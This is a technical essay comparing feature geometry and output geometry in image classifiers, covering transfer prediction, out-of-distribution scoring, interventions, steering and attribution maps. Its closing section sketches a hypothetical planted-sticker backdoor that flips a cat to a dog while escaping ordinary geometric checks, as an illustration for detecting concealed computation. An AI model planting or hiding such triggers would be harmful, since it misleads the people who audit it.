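Mahaut and Baroni compared two classifiers, a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, with two models trained for other purposes. DINOv2 learns without labels, and iGPT learns to predict the next pixel. They measured the edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness of 2,000 photographs. For each property, they put the 100 highest, 100 middle and 100 lowest photographs into separate groups, nine in all. They then counted how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one group with it.

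In the early layers of all four models, more than 48 percent of neighbours shared a group, compared with the 15.2 percent expected if the images were arranged at random. The share fell considerably in the late layers of the two classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. In another test, neighbours in the classifiers' later layers increasingly depicted things people call by the same names. This fits the odd-one-out results, where later layers generally matched people better than earlier ones.

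A neighbour test measures how much a property affects distances, and a property can have little effect on distances but still be present in the features. Suppose colour warmth varies by 1 unit along one feature, while pose and breed vary by 10 units along two others. A linear probe can read the warmth exactly, but an image's nearest neighbours will mostly share its pose and breed, so the probe and neighbour results are compatible. The neighbour test therefore does not show that the classifier discards colour, although an image search that uses late classifier features would return fewer pictures with matching colours.

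The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training for classification either. DINOv2 has more than three times as many parameters as either classifier, and the models had different training data. Mahaut and Baroni mention DINOv2's larger hidden layers as one possible reason it retains more.

### Predicting poor transfer from feature geometry

People often have to choose a pretrained network before testing it on the new task. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for measurements on familiar images that predict how well a network's penultimate features will work for new classes.

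They treat the features of each class as a cloud of points. A simple measure of a cloud's dimension is the participation ratio:

(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where λ_i is the variance along the cloud's i-th principal direction. If four directions have equal variance, the ratio is 4. If one has a variance of 1 and the other three have 0.1, it is about 1.6.

Three further measures take account of the classification task. Chou and colleagues project the features onto randomly chosen subspaces and ask how many dimensions are needed for the classes to remain linearly separable at least half the time. That number is

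N = P·D / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²))

Here P is the number of classes, D is the effective dimension of the clouds, and R is their spread relative to their centres. Ψ, the utility, ranges from 0 to 1 and approaches 0 when classes collapse to single points. D, R and Ψ all give more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. With P = 2, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 1, N is 10. Halving D halves N, so a lower dimension makes the familiar classes easier to separate.

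Chou and colleagues trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, learning rates, weight penalties and random seeds. All the networks labelled more than 99 percent of the training images and between 88 and 95 percent of the test images correctly. They then froze the networks' features and trained new linear classifiers on them for CIFAR-100 or a shrunken version of ImageNet. Networks with lower effective dimension and utility on CIFAR-10 tended to do worse on the new classes.

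Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and scores based on the outputs, such as average confidence and the entropy of the softmax probabilities, were weak and inconsistent predictors. Chou and colleagues suspect that the outputs discard too much of the information in the features. That is plausible, but the experiment compares the detailed geometry of the features with single-number summaries of the outputs. Computing the participation ratio for the logits as well would give a fairer comparison.

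A high dimension is a sign of good transfer only among networks that have learned the original task about equally well. Untrained networks also have a high dimension, but they transfer poorly.

When the new images were noisy, pixelated or otherwise corrupted versions of the original ten classes, accuracy on clean images was the best predictor, though not a reliable one. The network kept its original readout in this test, so there was no new classifier that could use information the old readout ignored.

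Chou and colleagues also tested their rule on 20 architectures for which the software library PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights, the second always with higher ImageNet accuracy. The rule was to prefer the set with higher effective dimension and utility, and they tested whether that set transferred better to nine other datasets. For the 14 architectures in their table of results, the rule was correct in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 percent. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was correct in 40 of the same comparisons, or 32 percent. They report 37 percent for ImageNet accuracy, which seems to cover all 20 architectures.

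These figures make the rule look more discriminating than it is. It favoured the first set of weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, and always choosing the first set would have been right in 85 comparisons, or 67 percent. The rule was right in seven more, all because it favoured the second set for Wide ResNet-50-2. For the two largest vision transformers, it was right in only 5 of 18 comparisons. The second sets often came from newer training recipes with techniques such as label smoothing, which reduced transfer in the earlier comparison of losses. The geometry may therefore reflect a difference in recipe that many of these architectures share. The CIFAR-10 experiments are better evidence because they varied the training settings systematically.

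### Detecting unfamiliar images

A classifier has to choose one of its classes even when an image belongs to none of them. The simplest sign of such an image is a low top probability. Another score, energy, uses the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, which is the function L(h) from the account of the softmax. Adding the same amount to every logit raises L(h) but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so energy uses information in the logits that the probabilities lack. Neither score changes when the features change in a way that the readout erases.

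Virtual-logit matching, the method that the 2022 paper *ViM* introduced, combines logits with features. It has four steps:

1. Find the main directions in which the features of the training images vary.
2. For a new image, measure the length of the part of its feature vector that lies outside those directions.
3. Multiply this length by a constant, chosen so that its average over the training images equals their average top logit. The result is the virtual logit.
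4. Add the virtual logit to the real ones and apply the softmax. The probability of the extra class is the score for unfamiliarity.

Suppose a classifier has two classes and an average top logit of 8.

| Image | Real logits | Virtual logit | Unfamiliarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical training image | (8, 0) | 8 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary logits, unusual features | (8, 0) | 12 | 0.98 |
| Low logits, ordinary features | (4, 0) | 8 | 0.98 |

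A typical familiar image scores about 0.5, so the score can rank images but is not the probability that an image is unfamiliar. The first two images have identical logits, so no score based on the outputs alone could separate them. The first and third have the same virtual logit, so the feature measurement alone could not separate those. The method can still miss an unfamiliar image whose features lie along the usual directions and produce a high logit for a known class.

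## Interventions, explanations and the case for reading each space

A feature can correlate with an output even if the network doesn't use the feature. Suppose h₂ in the miniature cat-and-dog classifier measures grass, and in a set of photographs most cats are on lawns while most dogs are indoors. Across those photographs, h₂ rises with the probability of "cat", even though the readout gives it a weight of zero.

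An intervention separates the two possibilities by changing a feature and recalculating the output. Raising h₂ from 2 to 6 in image A leaves the probability of "cat" at 0.98, while lowering h₁ from 2.5 to 2 reduces it to 0.5. The readout therefore depends on h₁ and not on h₂, regardless of how the features are correlated in the photographs.

A change δ in the penultimate features changes the logits by Wδ, so its effect can be calculated from the final-layer weights W without an intervention. Interventions are more informative at earlier layers, where several nonlinear steps separate the change from the output. At any layer, though, how to interpret the result depends on whether the altered vector resembles one that a real image could produce.

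### Interventions that produce unnatural features

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions can push a network's internal vectors outside their natural range. One common intervention copies a single coordinate from one input's internal vector into another's. Suppose the vectors of a class fill a disc of radius 1, and two of them lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1) relative to its centre. Copying the first coordinate of the first vector into the second produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that copying coordinates eventually has this effect for almost any shape. They also found that three popular intervention methods moved internal vectors away from their natural distribution.

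This divergence does not invalidate a claim about the output if it lies in directions that do not affect the output. It can still invalidate a more detailed claim, such as how much each feature contributes. If a logit equals h₁ + h₂, raising h₁ by 5 and lowering h₂ by 5 leaves the logit unchanged but changes each feature's contribution by 5.

Other unnatural vectors activate pathways that ordinary inputs do not. The output may then change as the researcher predicted, but through a mechanism that the network does not normally use. A successful intervention is therefore better evidence of how the network normally works when the altered vector stays close to those that ordinary inputs produce.

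### Straight and curved paths through a language model

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether interventions work better when they follow the natural arrangement of a model's internal vectors. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, on questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The other tasks involved months, letters and ages.

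They fitted one curve to the internal vectors and another to the outputs:

1. They took the vectors from a late layer and kept the 64 directions with the most variation.
2. They averaged the vectors of all questions with the same answer, which gave one point for Monday, one for Tuesday and so on.
3. They drew a smooth curve through these points, called the activation manifold. It is a closed loop for days and months, and an open curve for letters and ages.
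4. They averaged the output probabilities for each answer, took their square roots and fitted a second curve, the behaviour manifold.

The square roots make ordinary distance proportional to the Hellinger distance between probability distributions:

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

Measuring this distance along the curve keeps it from saturating. Suppose the model gives the correct day a probability of 0.9 and each neighbouring day 0.05. The direct distance from Monday is 0.76 to Tuesday, 0.97 to Wednesday and 1, the maximum, to Thursday. Adding the day-to-day distances instead gives 0.76, 1.52 and 2.28, which preserves the order of the week.

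Wurgaft and colleagues correlated distances along the behaviour curve with two distances between the internal vectors, one along the activation curve and one in a straight line. They then moved the vectors from one answer to another along each kind of path and measured how far the resulting outputs were from the behaviour curve.

| Task | Correlation, curved distance | Correlation, straight distance | Output departure, curved path | Output departure, straight path |
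|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations for letters and ages are less remarkable than they look. The fitting procedure makes both curves pass through the answers in the same order, so distances along both must grow as answers get farther apart in that order. Suppose four letters are separated by steps of 1, 2 and 1 on one curve, and by 2, 1 and 2 on the other. The long steps on one curve correspond to the short steps on the other, yet the correlation between the two curves' distances, taken over all six pairs of letters, is still 0.81.

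The interventions provide better evidence. Probability moved through the intermediate answers in order along the curved path, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight path, it jumped between answers that were not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day. On average, outputs along the straight path strayed 2.8 times as far from the behaviour curve as those along the curved path.

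Part of that difference may arise because the straight-line method replaced the whole vector, while the curved method changed only the 64 selected directions. Restricting both methods to those 64 directions would isolate the effect of the path's shape.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a path along the behaviour curve and searching for internal vectors that would produce those outputs. The search began from a straight line, but its solution bent towards the activation curve. The R² for the match was between 0.75 and 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, it was only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

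The search covered only the 32 directions along which natural vectors vary most. Other paths through the full space may produce the same outputs, for example by also moving along directions that don't affect the outputs. The result therefore shows that natural-looking vectors can produce natural outputs, but it doesn't show that only such vectors can.

### How far the result carries over to image classifiers

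The one vision model in Wurgaft and colleagues' study is a small network that predicts the next frame of a video game in which a car tries to climb out of a valley. Moving the network's internal vector along the activation curve made the car move smoothly up the hill in the decoded frames. Moving it in a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars, followed by a jump to the final position.

Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 in this model. But the "behaviour" was a softmax that Wurgaft and colleagues calculated from the distances between the internal vector and the average vectors for different positions. Both curves came from the same vectors, so some agreement was built in. The decoded frames are more independent evidence because the model's own decoder produced them.

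An ImageNet classifier differs from these models in two important ways. Its classes have no single order, so there may be no natural curve from leopard to lorry. Its logits are also a linear readout of its penultimate features, so a straight path through the features is a straight path through the logits. Along such a path, each class has the highest logit on at most one stretch, although a third class may have it between the two end classes.

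Under complete neural collapse, no third class has the highest logit anywhere on the straight line between two class averages. At the midpoint, those two classes have equal logits and every other class has a lower one. A curved path between the averages therefore has no intermediate classes to pass through in order.

The number of classes may also matter. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), a follow-up, learned its geometry with an encoder trained to reflect the outputs. As the number of classes grew, this geometry began to disagree with the model's behaviour along the path, though the endpoint remained correct. Wurgaft and colleagues' method could be useful for classifiers with ordered outputs, such as those that estimate age from photographs, but their results do not establish that feature and output geometry agree in a standard 1,000-class network.

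### Steering with the softmax geometry

Park and colleagues tested a method that uses the pulled-back metric directly. In their vision model, MetaCLIP-2, a caption supplies the vector h and each picture supplies a weight vector, the reverse of an image classifier, where the picture supplies h. The softmax gives the probability that each picture matches the caption.

To turn a cat caption into a dog caption, ordinary Euclidean steering adds a direction β that separates the two concepts. Dual steering instead moves the probability-weighted average of the picture vectors, Σ_k p_k w_k, in the direction β. For a small step δ, this means solving

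Mδ = εβ

where M is the pulled-back metric and ε sets the size of the step.

Suppose there are only three pictures, with the vectors below, and the caption starts at (10, 0). Both methods continue until the cat and dog pictures are equally probable.

| Picture | Vector | Probability at the start | Halfway, Euclidean steering | Halfway, dual steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 0.949 | 0.101 | 0.475 |
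| Dog | (0, 1) | 0.00004 | 0.101 | 0.475 |
| Cat and dog together | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.051 | 0.799 | 0.051 |

Euclidean steering passes through (5, 5), which strongly favours the picture containing both animals. Dual steering moves probability from the cat to the dog without changing that picture's probability.

Park and colleagues observed the same kind of difference in MetaCLIP-2. When Euclidean steering started from "a photo of one cat", the best match at intermediate steps was a picture of a cat and a dog. Dual steering moved probability from the cat pictures to the corresponding dog pictures, including from "cat and bicycle" to "dog and bicycle".

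They repeated the comparison with computer-generated coloured shapes and with photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Both methods reached the target concept, but dual steering better preserved the rest of the output distribution. It kept more probability on the relevant pairs of pictures and changed the other contents and their ranking less.

These results agree with a theorem by Park and colleagues. Under certain assumptions, they prove that among all vectors with a chosen score on the concept probe, dual steering finds the one whose output distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the starting distribution. The theorem's guarantee about unrelated concepts also assumes that the probe score determines the probability of the target concept. This assumption did not hold in the experiments, where captions altered by dual steering typically had a lower target probability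 than natural captions with the same probe score.

Preserving the outputs can also require unnatural internal vectors. In the three-picture example, the halfway vector under dual steering is about (−5.4, −5.4), which points away from all three pictures. A ResNet could not produce this vector because its features cannot be negative.

Under saturation, when one or two pictures have nearly all the probability, M is effectively low-rank, so the equation for δ may have no solution. Park and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to M, which makes the equation solvable, but the first steps then do not exactly follow β. Euclidean steering sometimes works nearly as well, particularly when β is the difference between the average vectors for the two concepts.

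The algebra applies to an image classifier if class weights replace the picture vectors. The benefit is less certain because ImageNet has few pairs of classes that differ in only one concept.

### Explaining a logit or a probability

The choice of output space also affects heat maps that show which parts of a photograph supported a prediction. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) compared maps for logits, which they call the "penultimate layer", with maps for softmax probabilities.

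One method replaces one small square of a photograph at a time with plausible alternatives based on the surrounding pixels. The original square was evidence for a class if replacing it lowers that class's score, and evidence against the class if replacing it raises the score.

When AlexNet, a convolutional network, classified a photograph of an elephant, its three highest-scoring classes were all types of elephant. The three logit maps looked alike because similar parts of the animal supported each type. The probability maps differed and showed the ears as the crucial evidence for one type over the others.

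A simplified example shows how both maps can be correct. ImageNet's elephant classes are African elephant, Indian elephant and tusker. Suppose their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and we calculate how much each score falls when the trunk or the ears are hidden.

| Hidden region | Fall in the three logits | Fall in the three probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ears | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.043, −0.040, −0.003 |

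The trunk supports all three classes equally, so it disappears from the probability map. The ears also support all three logits, but the African elephant's most, so hiding them raises the probabilities of the other two classes.

For heat maps calculated from gradients, Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, shows that the probability map is a weighted sum of differences between logit maps. The underlying formula is

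∇p_c = p_c Σ_k p_k (∇z_c − ∇z_k)

Evidence that two classes share cancels in the differences. If one class has a probability close to 1, the values across the whole map also shrink. With probabilities of 0.999, 0.00075 and 0.00025, hiding the ears lowers the first probability by only about 0.0002. The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), avoid this shrinkage and fall by about 0.18 in both cases. Zintgraf and colleagues used log-odds for their probability maps, so this shrinkage does not explain the difference between their elephant maps.

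Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should cover the logits or the probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that training with cross-entropy treats the probabilities as the intended output, even when the software accepts logits. That argument depends on the loss, because training with squared error, one of the nine losses Kornblith and colleagues compared, fits the logits directly.

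Tests of attribution accuracy have not settled the question either. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) used classifiers with planted triggers, so the cause of a prediction was known. Methods based on class activation maps tended to do better when explaining probabilities, while methods that add up gradients along a path did better with logits. The difference between logits and probabilities narrowed as the number of classes increased.

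A logit map is suited to showing what in a picture supports "African elephant", while a probability map is suited to showing what makes that class more likely than the alternatives. Using a logit map to explain why the classifier favored African elephant over the alternatives would attribute the choice to the trunk, which did not affect it.

### The case for outputs

One view is that an account of what a classifier does should start from its outputs. People and other software receive the label or the probabilities, and the features affect them only through those outputs. Feature coordinates are also partly arbitrary, since a later layer can undo a rotation, which is why Ramesh and colleagues compare networks by their probabilities.

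This position still requires a choice between logits and probabilities, and the conclusions of an audit cover only the images tested.

A more basic objection is that auditing a network's outputs may not reveal how well its features can be reused for another task. Suppose we remove h₂ from the miniature classifier. The old and new networks have identical outputs for every image, tested or not. If someone then trains a new readout to detect grass, the network with h₂ can learn the task perfectly. The network without h₂ has no direct measure of grass and can only use whatever connection remains between grass and h₁.

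### The case for features

The opposing view is that features reveal intermediate structure and capacities that the current outputs do not show. Some of the best evidence comes from classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as the background. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko (2022) kept the features of such networks fixed and trained only a new last layer, using a small set of images in which the background did not predict the object.

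This simple change matched or outperformed the best existing methods on standard tests. It also made large ImageNet classifiers rely less on background and texture after minutes of training on one graphics processor. The features must already have contained useful information about the objects that the original readouts underused.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) found that retraining the readout reduces the weights on misleading features relative to those on useful ones. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), an average of 65 percent of the retrained readout's weights were zero for Waterbirds, a collection of images of birds on land and water backgrounds, and 96 percent for ISIC, a collection of skin images. A zero weight does not prove that a feature is irrelevant, because retraining can also assign zero weight to a useful feature that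 duplicates another.

A new readout cannot recover information that earlier layers have lost. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) tested a dataset that combines handwritten digits with CIFAR images and contains a perfectly correlated misleading cue. Retraining the readout raised accuracy from 49.2 to 68.1 percent, about halfway to a baseline network's 87.8 percent. The original network could still distinguish broad groups such as animals and vehicles with 96.8 percent accuracy, so the missing information was mainly about finer distinctions.

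Knowing that a feature measures the background also does not tell us how it affects a prediction. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) classified features of a robust ResNet-50 as core, meaning part of the object, or spurious, and found that spurious features helped the classifier with some classes and hurt it with others. To determine a feature's effect, we need the readout weights and the image's other features.

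Distances between features depend on scaling choices that need not affect the outputs. Someone who argues from feature geometry has to explain why the chosen distance is meaningful, for instance by showing that it predicts how easily a new readout can learn a task.

### The case for weighting features by their effect

A third approach keeps the features but measures distance with the pulled-back metric, so only feature changes that affect the current probabilities count. Rotating or stretching the features doesn't change these distances if the readout undoes the transformation. Unlike a comparison of outputs alone, the metric also shows which feature directions the current decision is sensitive to.

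In the miniature classifier, the metric gives h₂ zero weight everywhere. The weight of h₁ is 64p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "cat", so it varies between images.

| Value of h₁ | Probability of "cat" | Weight of h₁ | Weight of h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 16 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.98 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 0.999994 | 0.0004 | 0 |

At h₁ = 3.5, both weights are close to zero, but for different reasons. The readout depends only on h₁, so changing h₂ has no effect. A small change in h₁ has little effect because the prediction is so confident. Someone who looked only at this image might conclude that the classifier uses neither feature.

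Measuring distances between centred logits removes this saturation and gives h₁ the same weight in every image. The distances still do not reflect h₂, because no metric derived from the current readout can detect information that the readout discards. They are therefore useful for explaining a particular decision, but poorly suited to assessing what another readout could do.

### A background that the readout ignores

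We can compare the three positions on the miniature classifier, with h₂ as the background. Image A shows a cat indoors, B shows a cat on a lawn, and C shows a dog indoors.

| Method | Result | Supported claim | Claim that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance | C is closest to A | A and C have similar features by this measure | The classifier finds it hard to tell A from C |
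| Linear probe for grass on the features | Perfect accuracy | The features contain the background, and a new readout could use it | The current readout uses the background |
| Output audit with changed backgrounds | No change in the probabilities | These background changes do not affect these predictions | The network contains no information about the background |
| Pulled-back metric at A | No weight on h₂ | Small changes in h₂ do not affect this prediction | The background would remain unused after retraining |

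The audit in the table assumes that changing the background of a photograph changes h₂ but not h₁. In a real network, earlier layers might use the lawn to recognise the animal, so that a cat on a lawn gets a higher h₁ than the same cat indoors. The prediction would then depend on the background even though the readout gives no weight to the direction labelled "background". Changing the photograph would reveal this effect, but changing h₂ directly would not.

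A probe on the logits can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose half the photographs show cats and half show dogs, with 90 percent of the cats on grass and 90 percent of the dogs indoors. A probe could predict grass from the logits with 90 percent accuracy by guessing "grass" for every cat. Testing the probe on cats alone would remove this shortcut. If h₁ is unrelated to grass within each class, the logits would then be useless for detecting grass, while the features would still give perfect accuracy.

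For someone who will use this classifier only to label cats and dogs, the background audit is the most relevant analysis. Someone who plans to reuse its features needs the probe as well. The nearest-neighbour result is useful for searching images by similarity, provided users understand that a similar background can outweigh a difference in species.

### Disagreement and concealed computation

Feature geometry and output geometry can differ greatly without the network doing anything that its outputs conceal. This happens in the miniature classifier because h₂ cannot influence the prediction on any image. Unused dimensions and saturation produce the same kind of disagreement in ordinary classifiers.

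Concealed computation would change the output for some inputs but have no visible effect in ordinary tests. Suppose we add a third feature, h₃, which is 0 for every normal photograph and 1 when a small planted sticker appears. The readout adds 20h₃ to the dog logit. With the sticker, image A's logits change from (2, −2) to (2, 18), and the classifier confidently labels the cat a dog.

On normal photographs, h₃ changes no feature distance or output, so feature geometry and output geometry agree exactly as well as they did before we added it. Comparing the two would therefore miss the concealed pathway, even though it would detect the harmless disagreement that h₂ causes.

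Setting h₃ to 1 directly would show that the readout responds to it. But as Grant and colleagues' distinction implies, the resulting vector might be one that no image ever produces. To show that the pathway matters in use, an investigator would have to find a real input, such as a photograph with the sticker, that activates h₃ and changes the label.
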